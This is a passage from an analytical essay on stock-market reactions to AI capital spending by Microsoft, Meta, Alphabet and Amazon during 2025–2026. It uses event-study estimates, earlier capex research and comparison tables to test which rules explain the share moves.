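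Microsoft and Meta are also large parts of these benchmarks, so subtracting a benchmark's return removes some of the company's own move. Meta's jump was the main reason its sector rose 2.9%, so the 7.5% estimate of its abnormal return is too low.

A rough correction can remove Microsoft's own fall from IGV's. Microsoft was the fund's largest holding, at 9.7% a few days later, according to *Beaten-Down Software ETF Approaches Key Support Level*. Its 10% fall therefore took about one percentage point off the fund. The other holdings accounted for the remaining 3.9 points or so, an average fall of 4.4%. Measured against them, Microsoft's abnormal return was −5.6%.

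The problem is worse with an index that Microsoft dominates. The S&P 500 Software and Services Index was down 8.7% on Thursday when Microsoft was down 12.1%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over*. That seems to leave an abnormal return of only −3.4%. But if Microsoft made up half of the index, for example, its own fall would account for six of the 8.7 points, and the other companies would have fallen only 5.3%.

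### The software sell-off

Software shares had been falling for weeks before Microsoft reported. By Thursday, the software ETF IGV had lost more than 13% in January and was heading for its worst month since October 2008, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*.

Two other companies' results added to Thursday's losses. SAP, a German company that makes software for tasks such as payroll and inventory, fell more than 16% during the day after its cloud backlog and 2026 revenue forecast disappointed analysts. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office tasks, was down 11% at one point, even though its subscription revenue forecast beat analysts' estimates.

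Companies that had published no news fell too. Salesforce lost 7% and Workday 8%, according to The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled*. Investors were therefore selling shares across the industry as well as reacting to individual results.

Investors feared that AI would replace business software or reduce the number of people who use it. Heise's *AI eats Software* (2026) explains that most business software companies charge for each user. A customer that pays $30 a month for each of its 1,000 office workers spends $360,000 a year. If AI agents let 800 people do the same work, its bill falls to $288,000, even if it likes the software as much as before. Customers might also use AI coding tools to write their own programs, or switch to start-ups that build their products around AI.

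Microsoft was exposed to all of this. The division that sells Office subscriptions brought in $34.1 billion in the December quarter, 42% of the company's revenue. Its operating margin was 60%, so it earned about $20.5 billion, more than half of Microsoft's operating income. The division also sells Dynamics 365, business software that competes with SAP and Salesforce.

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January, had made the threat to Office easier to picture. It could write reports and create spreadsheets, work that people usually do in Word and Excel. Reitzes of Melius Research told CNBC it was "a little embarrassing" for Microsoft that Anthropic had built it in 10 days.

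Meta had much less to fear because it charges advertisers for ads, rather than charging employers for each worker who uses its software. Better AI was already helping Meta choose which ads to show, and cheaper software would lower its costs.

A later sell-off gives another way to estimate how much the fear of AI replacing software lowered Microsoft's shares on January 29. Software shares fell again on February 3 after Anthropic released new tools for Cowork, and Microsoft reported no results that day. *Tech stocks go into free fall* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Microsoft fell 2.9% and Salesforce 6.9%, a ratio of about 0.42. Salesforce lost about 7% on January 29. If the same ratio held then, the fear would have taken about 3% off Microsoft's shares.

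The timing suggests a similar figure. Microsoft's shares were already down 6.8% shortly before the market opened on Thursday, and they lost about three more percentage points by the close, as other software shares fell.

Each estimate has a weakness. The comparison with IGV's other holdings probably overstates the effect, because Microsoft's results also pushed those shares down. The February ratio comes from a single day, and some of Thursday's selling was surely a delayed response to Microsoft's own news. Still, the estimates all fall between 3% and 4.4%, or roughly $110 billion to $160 billion of the $357 billion loss.

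### Two opposite fears about AI

Investors who sold software shares thought AI would work so well that it would hurt companies that sell subscriptions. This was almost the opposite of the worry about Microsoft's capex, which was that AI would earn too little to pay for the data centers.

Both could turn out to be right. AI agents might replace a lot of office work while competition keeps the price of using them close to cost. Customers would then keep most of the savings, and Microsoft would lose Office revenue without earning much from its chips.

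If AI agents succeeded, companies might cancel their Office subscriptions, but Azure would sell more of the computing power that agents need, including to Anthropic. If AI disappointed, Microsoft's spending on it might not pay off, but companies would keep their Office subscriptions. The two risks therefore partly offset each other in the long run, though on January 29 both gave investors a reason to sell.

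The Economist argued that the software fear was overdone. It blamed slower sales mainly on the economy, since companies had bought heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. It also doubted that many customers would write their own programs. The in-house share of American companies' software investment fell from about 30% in the mid-1990s to half that by 2026. The magazine added that AI companies were selling their services below cost and would eventually have to raise prices to earn a return on their data centers, which would make homemade software more expensive.

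Investors did not treat all companies exposed to AI alike. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined other AI news on February 24 and found that shares fell most at companies whose revenue depended most directly on slow, expensive upgrades of old software. The paper describes its results as exploratory, but they fit the contrast between Microsoft and Meta.

### The Windows forecast

Hood forecast that the division that includes Windows would bring in about $1.1 billion less revenue the next quarter than analysts had estimated. Microsoft gave mostly temporary reasons. It had stopped supporting Windows 10 in October, which encouraged people to replace old computers, but that boost was fading. PC makers had also bought extra Windows licenses before an expected rise in memory prices and would now use up their stock. Hood forecast that license sales to PC makers would fall roughly 10% and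 warned that the result was harder to predict than usual.

Even a permanent shortfall would explain little of the fall in Microsoft's shares. Losing $1.1 billion of revenue every quarter would reduce yearly profit by about $1 billion, at the division's 27% operating margin and a 19% tax rate. At 29 times profit, Microsoft's valuation before the results, that lost profit is worth $28 billion, or 0.8 percentage points of the 10% fall. The loss could be larger, because a Windows license costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the revenue from a lost sale would have been profit. But about half of the fall came before Hood gave any forecast.

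The drop in Windows sales didn't happen that quarter. Microsoft later reported that license sales to PC makers had grown because the manufacturers kept adding to their inventory. In April, Hood gave another forecast for the division, with a midpoint $1.4 billion below expectations, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) guides Q4 revenue between USD 86.7-87.8bln*. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) reported that this time the shares barely moved in extended trading. A strong cloud forecast may have made up for the weak one, but a miss on Windows was evidently not enough to make the shares fall.

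### Why two companies are not enough

Subtracting the effects of the software sell-off and the Windows forecast leaves five to seven percentage points of Microsoft's fall. An event study can't divide the remainder among capital spending, Azure's growth, the lower cloud margin and OpenAI's share of the backlog, because investors learned about all four on the same evening.

McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, list three conditions for crediting an abnormal return to one event:

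- The market absorbs new information quickly.
- Investors did not expect the event.
- No other important news arrives at the same time.

The third condition clearly isn't met. The second is only partly met, because investors already expected heavy spending and only the amount above their expectations could surprise them.

Earnings surprises don't distinguish the two stocks either. In MacKinlay's worked example, a report is good news if earnings are more than 2.5% above forecasts, and both companies' reports meet that threshold.

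A simple calculation shows the problem with inferring a general rule from two companies. Suppose investors reacted only to surprises in capex and in the revenue forecast for the next quarter. Microsoft's revenue forecast matched the consensus, so capex would have to explain its entire abnormal return of −9.9%. Applying the same penalty to Meta's capex shows how much its revenue forecast must have added to its return.

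| | Bloomberg capex consensus | Visible Alpha capex consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's capex above consensus | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Implied fall in a share for each 1% of extra capex | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Meta's capex forecast above consensus | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Implied effect of Meta's capex on its shares | −36% | −14% |
| Implied effect of Meta's revenue forecast | +46% | +25% |

The estimated penalty more than doubles when the calculation uses a different firm's consensus. The calculation also implies that Meta's spending plan alone would have wiped out a third of its value, which is hard to believe. Other causes must have contributed to Microsoft's fall, but if the calculation included even one more, endless combinations of effects would fit the same two price moves.

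Comparing two companies can disprove a simple rule, such as that a larger capex surprise always means a larger fall in the share price. Researchers need hundreds of announcements to find out how shares usually respond, so that the effects of other news tend to average out.

### How shares usually respond to capital spending

The classic study, *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (McConnell and Muscarella, 1985), found that investors usually welcomed higher capital spending. It examined 658 announcements from 1975 to 1981 and measured returns over two days, the day an announcement appeared in print and the day before.

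| Announcement | Number | Average two-day return | Return in a normal two-day period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial companies, higher spending | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% |
| Industrial companies, lower spending | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% |
| Public utilities, higher spending | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Public utilities, lower spending | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% |

More than a third of the industrial companies had released other news on the same day. Leaving those companies out raised the average gain on higher spending slightly, to 1.30%, so the other news did not cause the gain.

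The utilities help explain it, because regulators set their prices so that they earn only roughly the return investors require. A new power station then adds about as much value as it costs, so the share price shouldn't change. Investors seem to have expected other companies to earn more than that on their new factories and equipment. But when companies raised their budgets for finding resources such as oil, their shares fell 0.55% on average, which suggests that investors expected companies to waste much of the money.

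Investors in AI companies have to make the same judgment about returns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) expresses it as a minimum for the yearly revenue that AI equipment must bring in:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + required return × invested capital

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that last six years and cost $0.5 billion a year to run, and its investors require an 8% return. In the first year it needs $3 billion in revenue: $1.7 billion to cover depreciation, $0.5 billion for running costs and $0.8 billion for the investors' return. If the chips last only four years, it needs $3.8 billion. The same purchase can raise one company's share price and lower another's, depending on how much revenue investors expect and for how long.

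The 1985 averages are a poor guide to the size of the moves in January 2026. In that study, the typical budget change was 9% to 36% of the previous budget and less than 1% of the company's market value. The midpoint of Meta's plan was 73% above its 2025 spending, an increase equal to about 3% of its market value. Microsoft reported what it had spent in a past quarter, which McConnell and Muscarella did not study. *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2003) also pointed out that companies in the 1970s could choose which plans to publicize and probably favored those that investors would like. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, have to report their capex every quarter.

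Titman and his co-authors found a less flattering pattern over longer periods. They studied US stock returns from 1973 to 1996, with an average of 1,635 companies a year, and scored each company on how unusual its investment was:

score = latest capex as a share of sales ÷ its average over the previous three years − 1

A company that normally spends 10% of its sales on capex and then spends 15% scores 0.5. The researchers sorted companies into five groups by this score. The two groups with the lowest scores earned about 2% a year more than the two with the highest, after adjusting for differences such as company size and recent returns. The gap lasted for five years.

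They attributed the gap to some managers expanding their companies for their own benefit and investors being slow to notice. The gap was wider among companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers have more freedom to spend, although that difference was statistically weak. The gap disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when hostile takeovers threatened managers who wasted money.

A gap of 2% a year is too small to explain a 10% move in one day, but it suggests that investors often react too favorably to a spending plan at first. The gap was larger for companies with strong cash flow, which Microsoft and Meta both had.

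Recent studies of AI and share prices have mostly measured reactions to new products. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases of leading AI models. Over the three days around a release, shares that normally move most closely with AI use beat those that move least with it by about 1.1%, after adjusting for the market.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that the shares of Apple, which spent relatively little on AI, held up better than those of several other large technology companies when investors worried about an AI bubble in late 2025 and early 2026. In June 2025, when investors were more optimistic about AI, Apple's shares had fallen after it announced AI features that they found underwhelming. Apple differs from those companies in many other ways, so its example is only weak evidence that investors were avoiding capital spending itself.

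## How did investors judge AI spending before and after January 2026?

Investors judged both companies differently at other times. In October 2025, they sold Meta's shares heavily after a spending warning much like the plan they accepted in January. In July 2026, they bought Microsoft and sold Meta, and in October 2026 Meta's shares fell again when its capex exceeded the cash its business brought in. By October 29, Microsoft's shares were 10% above their price before the January results, while Meta's were 7% below theirs. No simple rule about capex explains all these reactions, but a rule based on revenue growth comes close for these two companies.

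### October 2025: a warning without a strong forecast

Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, all reported results on October 29, 2025, and expected their AI spending to keep growing. Alphabet's shares rose sharply, while Microsoft's were down about 3%, according to the financial site Sherwood News. MarketBeat reported that Meta's shares closed more than 11% lower, their biggest fall after an earnings report in three years.

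Meta's quarter had been good apart from a large one-time tax charge. Revenue rose 26% to $51.4 billion, about 4% above analysts' average forecast. Without the charge, Meta would have earned $7.25 a share against the $6.72 forecast, according to Newsday. But Meta expected capex to rise by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025, and total expenses to grow at a faster percentage rate, Barchart (2025) reported.

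Three months later Meta put a number on that warning, $43 billion to $63 billion more than in 2025, and its shares rose 10.4%. The revenue forecasts that came with the two announcements were very different:

- In October, Meta forecast $56 billion to $59 billion for the next quarter. The midpoint was only 0.2% above the consensus and implied growth of about 19%, down from 26%.
- In January, the midpoint was about 7% above the consensus and implied growth of about 30%, up from 24%.

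Investors had also had three months to get used to the idea of much higher spending. That can't be the whole explanation, because the January plan was still well above what analysts had expected.

Microsoft's smaller fall followed a similar pattern. The company had exceeded its capex forecast. It had earlier predicted that spending growth would slow over its fiscal year, and now expected growth to speed up instead. Azure had grown 40%, but Microsoft forecast about 37% for the next quarter.

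Meta's lack of cloud customers could also explain why its shares fell furthest in October 2025. But by that reasoning, Microsoft's shares should have done better than Meta's in January 2026, when they fell and Meta's rose.

### February and April 2026

Amazon went further than either company in February, announcing that it would invest about $200 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion. Amazon's shares fell. Its extra $72 billion was almost five times its free cash flow in the year to September 2025, so investors could see that it would probably have to draw on its savings or borrow.

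Amazon later raised its capex plan to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said his company's increase was mainly due to higher memory chip prices. Higher capex therefore didn't always mean more computing power, since some of the money covered higher prices for the same chips.

Microsoft's capex dipped between January and March, as Hood had predicted in January. The company's later figures for the rest of the year imply that it spent roughly $34 billion or less, down from $37.5 billion in the previous quarter. Its shares barely moved in extended trading in April, even though it also gave a strong cloud forecast. If high spending had been investors' main complaint, the dip might have helped the shares more.

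Meta raised both ends of its capex range by $10 billion, to $125 billion to $145 billion. By May 29 its shares were at $632.51, according to MarketBeat. That was 14% below their January 29 close and lower than their price before the January results.

### July 2026: the reactions reverse

On July 29 the two companies reported on the same evening again. Microsoft's shares rose and Meta's fell.

Microsoft spent $41 billion on capital expenditures in the quarter, about 70% more than a year earlier. An early Axios report, *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*, showed the shares up 2.4% in extended trading. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) showed them up 9% later in the evening. As in January, much of the move seems to have come after the first announcement, but this time the later news helped the shares.

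The two quarters looked surprisingly alike on the measures that reporters usually put first.

| | January 2026 report | July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Capex growth on a year earlier | 66% | about 70% |
| Revenue growth | 17% | 18% |
| Revenue above consensus | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Adjusted earnings per share above consensus | 5% | 5%, without unusual gains |
| Share price before the report | $481.63 | about $390 |
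| Share move | −10% | +9% (extended trading) |

In July, Microsoft reported earnings of $4.74 a share, 12% above the forecast of $4.24. But 27 cents of that came from unusual accounting benefits, mostly a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, whose valuation had risen from $350 billion to $900 billion. Without those benefits, earnings were $4.47 a share.

So neither capex growth nor the size of the profit surprise can explain why the shares fell in one case and rose in the other. Three other things had changed.

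The first was Azure, whose quarterly revenue had risen from about $24 billion in the December quarter to $29.4 billion in the June quarter, a pace that would add about 50% in a year. In January, Microsoft had forecast no acceleration. Microsoft also revealed that Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion, which gave investors a dollar figure to compare with the spending.

Microsoft also left its spending plans for the rest of the calendar year unchanged, while some rivals were raising theirs. SiliconANGLE thought investors were probably relieved. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, said people had worried before the report that capital spending was outpacing the momentum of Azure and Copilot, but the results seemed to have calmed those fears.

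The shares had also fallen 19% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 had risen about 7%. Investors who have already lowered their valuation of a company don't need as much good news to raise their forecasts.

Some of the restraint on capex came from accounting. Microsoft planned to use more operating leases, which don't count as capex, and fewer finance leases, which do. With that change, it expected capex of roughly $175 billion. It also planned to depreciate new offices and data center buildings over 25 years instead of 15. On a $10 billion building, that cuts yearly depreciation from $667 million to $400 million without saving any cash.

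The two changes are probably connected. US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease when it covers most of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so Microsoft can keep more of its leases out of its capex figure, even though it still has to pay the rent.

Meta's July report was nearly the opposite. Revenue grew 28%, faster than in the December quarter, but expenses grew 55% to $42 billion. Net income fell 14% to $15.8 billion, below the $18.8 billion analysts had expected. Meta also raised the bottom of its capex range from $125 billion to $130 billion. Justin Post of Bank of America had expected Meta to lower the top of the range by $1 billion or $2 billion because it had announced 8,000 layoffs.

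Meta's shares were down 6.2% in the early report. The loss probably grew the next day, since a financial magazine later described a 7% fall in October as Meta's worst day since July. Investors had accepted a forecast of higher costs in January, but by July those costs had reduced profit by more than analysts expected.

The two stocks later reversed direction, but Microsoft's gain did not at first make up for its January loss. Baystreet.ca's *Why Microsoft Stock is Up, Meta Platforms Down* put Microsoft at $425 in extended trading, 2% below its January 29 close of $433.50 and 12% below its January 28 price. The 9% gain from $390 added about $35 a share, less than the $48 lost in January's 10% fall.

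### October 2026: Meta's free cash flow turns negative

Meta reported first in the next round of earnings, on October 21. Analysts had forecast $63.3 billion in revenue for the quarter, but Meta brought in $64.6 billion, a 26% increase, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Capex was $34.9 billion, 80% more than a year earlier. Meta again raised the bottom of its full-year capex range, to $135 billion, and kept the top at $145 billion.

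That range probably surprised few people, since its midpoint of $140 billion matched analysts' average forecast. But free cash flow had turned negative, at −$2.1 billion. Cash from operations, which is free cash flow plus capex, shows what had changed over the year.

| Meta, quarter | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
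| October to December 2025 | $36.2 billion | $22.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $31.8 billion | $31.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's cash from operations rose 9% between the two September quarters, while its capital spending rose 80%. Its advertising business was still growing quickly, but Meta was now spending more on data centers than its operations generated in cash.

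The settlement over young people's use of social media cut Meta's operating income to $13 billion, down 37% from a year earlier. Without it, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, up 12%. The settlement probably had much less effect on free cash flow, because Meta will pay the states over about a decade.

Meta's shares rose more than 5% in extended trading after it reported its results, but closed 7% lower the next day. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* attributed the fall to worries about free cash flow. A New Mexico judge's order that Meta pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal is a poor explanation for the reversal, because it came hours before the results and investors already knew about it when they bid the shares up that evening.

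The S&P 500 also fell 1.2% on October 22, so Meta's abnormal return was about −5.8% by the simple method.

Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares. Kiplinger reported that the shares would help pay for AI while preserving Zuckerberg's control of the company. In January, Li had said Meta might add outside financing, but investors now had to consider it a likely source of money.

While some investors saw the spending as a problem, Stephen Ju of UBS thought Meta was entering a "capex harvest cycle", in which three years of investment would start to produce better advertising and wider use of its AI products. Meta had released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, the week before. But Meta forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the December quarter, which implied that growth would slow to about 24%.

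Alphabet's fall a week later was much larger, with its shares dropping 12.6% on October 29, the worst day in their history. The company lost about $500 billion in market value, according to Dow Jones' *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026), well above the $357 billion Microsoft lost in January.

Alphabet didn't raise its spending plan. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss* reported that revenue and earnings both missed forecasts. Search advertising grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and Ygal Arounian of Wedbush thought this slowdown outweighed everything else in the earnings report. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, but this didn't reassure investors who feared that AI was weakening the search business that funds it.

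Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the quarter, and its long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the extra debt would cost about $5 billion a year. Alphabet earned $26 billion in that quarter alone, so it could easily afford the interest, but investors worried about how much more it might have to borrow.

Amazon was the last to report, that evening. Its cloud business grew 39.3%, the fastest in nearly five years, and Amazon expected it to grow 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, according to MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026). The shares still fell nearly 7% in extended trading. Total revenue and earnings were slightly below forecasts, and advertising growth was weak. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reported that free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion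 over 12 months.

### Was Microsoft rewarded for spending less?

Microsoft's report on October 28 stood out from the others. Azure grew 48%, revenue and profit beat forecasts, and free cash flow was $18.6 billion. Capex was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, and Hood now expected it to total about $170 billion for the calendar year.

Some commentators concluded that investors were rewarding restraint. *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes the television host Jim Cramer, who argued that Microsoft was the only big cloud company to reduce its spending plans and that its shares "went down the least."

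Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in extended trading, then closed 0.2% lower on October 29, while Alphabet's fell sharply. In the week to November 3, Microsoft lost 4.7%, Alphabet 12.1% and Oracle 6.3%. Thoelcke also reports that Amazon gained 8.5% that week, which is hard to reconcile with its falls on October 29. If that figure is right, Cramer's ranking is wrong.

The cut was also small, about 3% from the roughly $175 billion Microsoft had indicated in July, and Microsoft hadn't chosen it. Hood attributed the lower quarterly figure to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and she expected capex of more than $50 billion in the next quarter. Jim Lebenthal, an investor who appeared on another television program, called the decrease "very slight" and blamed the supply chain. Hood said demand still exceeded supply, so Microsoft would presumably have spent more if it could.

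Hood had forecast a similar dip in capex in January, also citing timing, and the shares kept falling. Since a delay didn't help the shares then, investors probably didn't see one as a sign of discipline in October. Azure's faster growth is the more obvious difference between the two months.

The argument about cash is stronger. Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in cash in the quarter, and it spent about $39 billion of that, or 68%, on property and equipment. Alphabet had to raise $41 billion by selling bonds and shares. Cramer thought investors had grown wary of large spending plans, especially those funded by borrowing or selling new shares. Both methods have a cost for existing shareholders, because new shares divide future profit among more owners and debt adds interest. Oracle's interest expense had risen 55% to $1.4 billion.

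But Microsoft's advantage was partly seasonal, and its free cash flow was 28% lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Cash from operations was $35.8 billion in the following December quarter. If it grew by 29%, as in the latest quarter, it would reach $46 billion, less than the capex Hood forecast. Microsoft doesn't pay cash up front for its leases, so free cash flow might stay positive, though probably not by much.

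### The fall in AI shares

The October reports also hurt companies that sell to the AI industry. On October 22, the day of Meta's fall, an index of chip shares lost nearly 6% and CoreWeave lost more than 10%. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 10.6% as Meta's outlook raised worries about how AI companies would finance themselves, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026).

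The fall in the supplier's shares is strange, because a supplier should gain when a customer raises the bottom of its spending range. It makes sense if investors doubted that the buying could last, because companies with negative free cash flow can only keep spending if someone lends them money or buys their shares.

Borrowing had also become more expensive. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, which influences the rate companies pay, passed 5.30% in October, its highest since 2002. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) listed the cost of borrowing among the pressures on future data center spending. It also reported that four out of five S&P 500 stocks rose on the day Alphabet fell, so at that point the worry was mostly confined to AI.

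Shares of chip and networking equipment makers fell heavily on November 5, two days after US elections in which voters rejected data centers (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% that day, according to The Next Web. Investors feared that politicians would stop construction, a separate concern from companies building too much. Tim Mulrooney of William Blair estimated that in the worst case about 9% of planned AI capacity was at risk from state governors who favored pausing construction.

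The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, losing 2.4%. The drop followed reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%.

### Buying against the January verdict

October 29 is the last day before the November sell-off for which the two prices can be compared, based on a listing in FinancialContent's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026).

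| | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| January 28, before the results | $481.63 | $668.73 |
| January 29, after the results | $433.50 | about $738 |
| October 29 | $530.14 | $624.52 |
| Change since January 28 | +10% | −7% |
| Change since January 29 | +22% | −15% |

In the nine months after the close on January 29, Microsoft's shares rose about 22% and Meta's fell about 15%. Microsoft then fell to $507.12 by November 3, still 5% above its price before the January results.

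Bill Ackman, who runs the investment firm Pershing Square, was among those who bet on a recovery. He began buying Microsoft shares in February. A share bought at $433.50 was worth about $390 just before the July report, a loss of 10%, and became profitable only after the report. Most professional investors weren't rushing to buy. Among the hedge funds Thoelcke cites, six were buying Microsoft and nine were selling as of June 30, while 15 were buying Amazon and seven were selling.

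Microsoft's share price in January may have been fair given what investors knew, even though the recovery made it look too low nine months later. Sellers couldn't have known that Azure's growth would rise from 39% to 48%, and Hood had not forecast such a rise.

### Three rules, tested

The table below shows investors' reactions. Growth is year-over-year revenue growth. An asterisk marks a share move from extended trading, which deserves less weight because it can reverse overnight, as Meta's did in October 2026 when it went from +5% to −7%.

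| Report | Capex news | Growth news | Free cash flow | Share move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | "Notably larger" increase in 2026 | 26%, forecast about 19% | $10.6 billion | −11% |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | $34.9 billion, above its forecast | Azure 40%, forecast about 37% | $25.7 billion | about −3% |
| Alphabet, October 2025 | Further growth planned | – | – | rose sharply |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | $37.5 billion, above consensus | Azure 39%, forecast 37–38% | $5.9 billion | −10% |
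| Meta, January 2026 | Plan 13% above consensus | 24%, forecast about 30% | $14.1 billion | +10.4% |
| Amazon, February 2026 | Plan of $200 billion, up 56% | – | – | fell |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Lower than the quarter before | Strong cloud forecast | – | almost none* |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | $41 billion, plan unchanged | Azure speeding up | – | +9%* |
| Meta, July 2026 | Bottom of range raised | 28%, but profit down 14% | $0.8 billion | −6.2%* |
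| Meta, October 2026 | Bottom of range raised | 26%, forecast about 24% | −$2.1 billion | −7% |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | $45.2 billion, below consensus | Azure 48% | $18.6 billion | −0.2% |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | Plan unchanged | Cloud doubled, search slowed to 12% | −$9.1 billion | −12.6% |
| Amazon, October 2026 | Plan unchanged | Cloud 39%, total 12% | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | −7%* |

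The simplest rule, that investors punish high capex, fits the evidence worst. Capex was high and rising at all of these companies throughout, so it can't explain why some shares rose. Meta in January 2026, Microsoft in July and Alphabet in October 2025 are all counterexamples.

The narrower claim that investors punish unexpected increases fits the evidence slightly better. It is consistent with Microsoft's gain in July, when the plan didn't change. But it doesn't explain why Meta's shares rose in January, when Meta's plan exceeded the consensus by more than Microsoft's spending did. It also doesn't explain Alphabet's fall, the largest in the table, because Alphabet didn't change its plan.

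**Investors punish capital spending without faster revenue growth.** This rule fits both January reactions and explains why investors reacted so badly to similar spending news from Meta in October 2025. It also fits Microsoft's recovery. For these two companies, it fails most clearly in July 2026, when Meta's shares fell even though its revenue was growing faster than in January. Meta's profit had dropped, and faster growth doesn't help shareholders much if it costs more than it brings in.

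The rule fits Alphabet and Amazon less well in October 2026. Their shares fell even though both were selling far more cloud computing, the business that much of their capex serves. Using total revenue instead would explain those falls, because search and advertising were weak. But then the rule can't explain Microsoft, whose total revenue grew 17% in the January report and 18% in the July one. The rule works only if investors looked at Azure for Microsoft and at everything except the cloud for Alphabet and Amazon. That is possible, since investors may look at whichever part of a company worries them most, but the rule is hard to disprove if the measure can be chosen after the shares have moved.

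**Investors sell a company's shares when its capital spending exceeds the cash from its operations.** This pattern held for all four companies in October 2026. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had negative free cash flow, and their shares fell by 7% or more. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive, and its shares hardly moved on the day. Amazon's fall in February also fits the pattern.

The rule that shares fall when AI spending uses up free cash flow failed badly in October 2025 and January 2026. Meta's shares fell 11% in October even though it had $10.6 billion of free cash flow. Microsoft's shares fell in both months, though its free cash flow was positive each time. Judging companies by their plans instead of their latest quarter doesn't fix the rule, because Meta's shares rose in January even though its plan already looked likely to use up nearly all its cash.

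Investors may have started to care more about cash during the year, as interest rates rose and companies began to borrow and sell shares. The share-price reactions to the four companies' October 2026 reports don't show whether this happened, because disappointing results would also explain them. Alphabet and Amazon missed their forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Meta missed on earnings, while Microsoft beat on both. But that explanation doesn't fit January, when Microsoft beat its forecasts and its shares fell 10%.

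For Microsoft and Meta alone, the rule about revenue growth is wrong in one of nine cases. That is a small sample, and it is easy to find a rule that fits past reactions.
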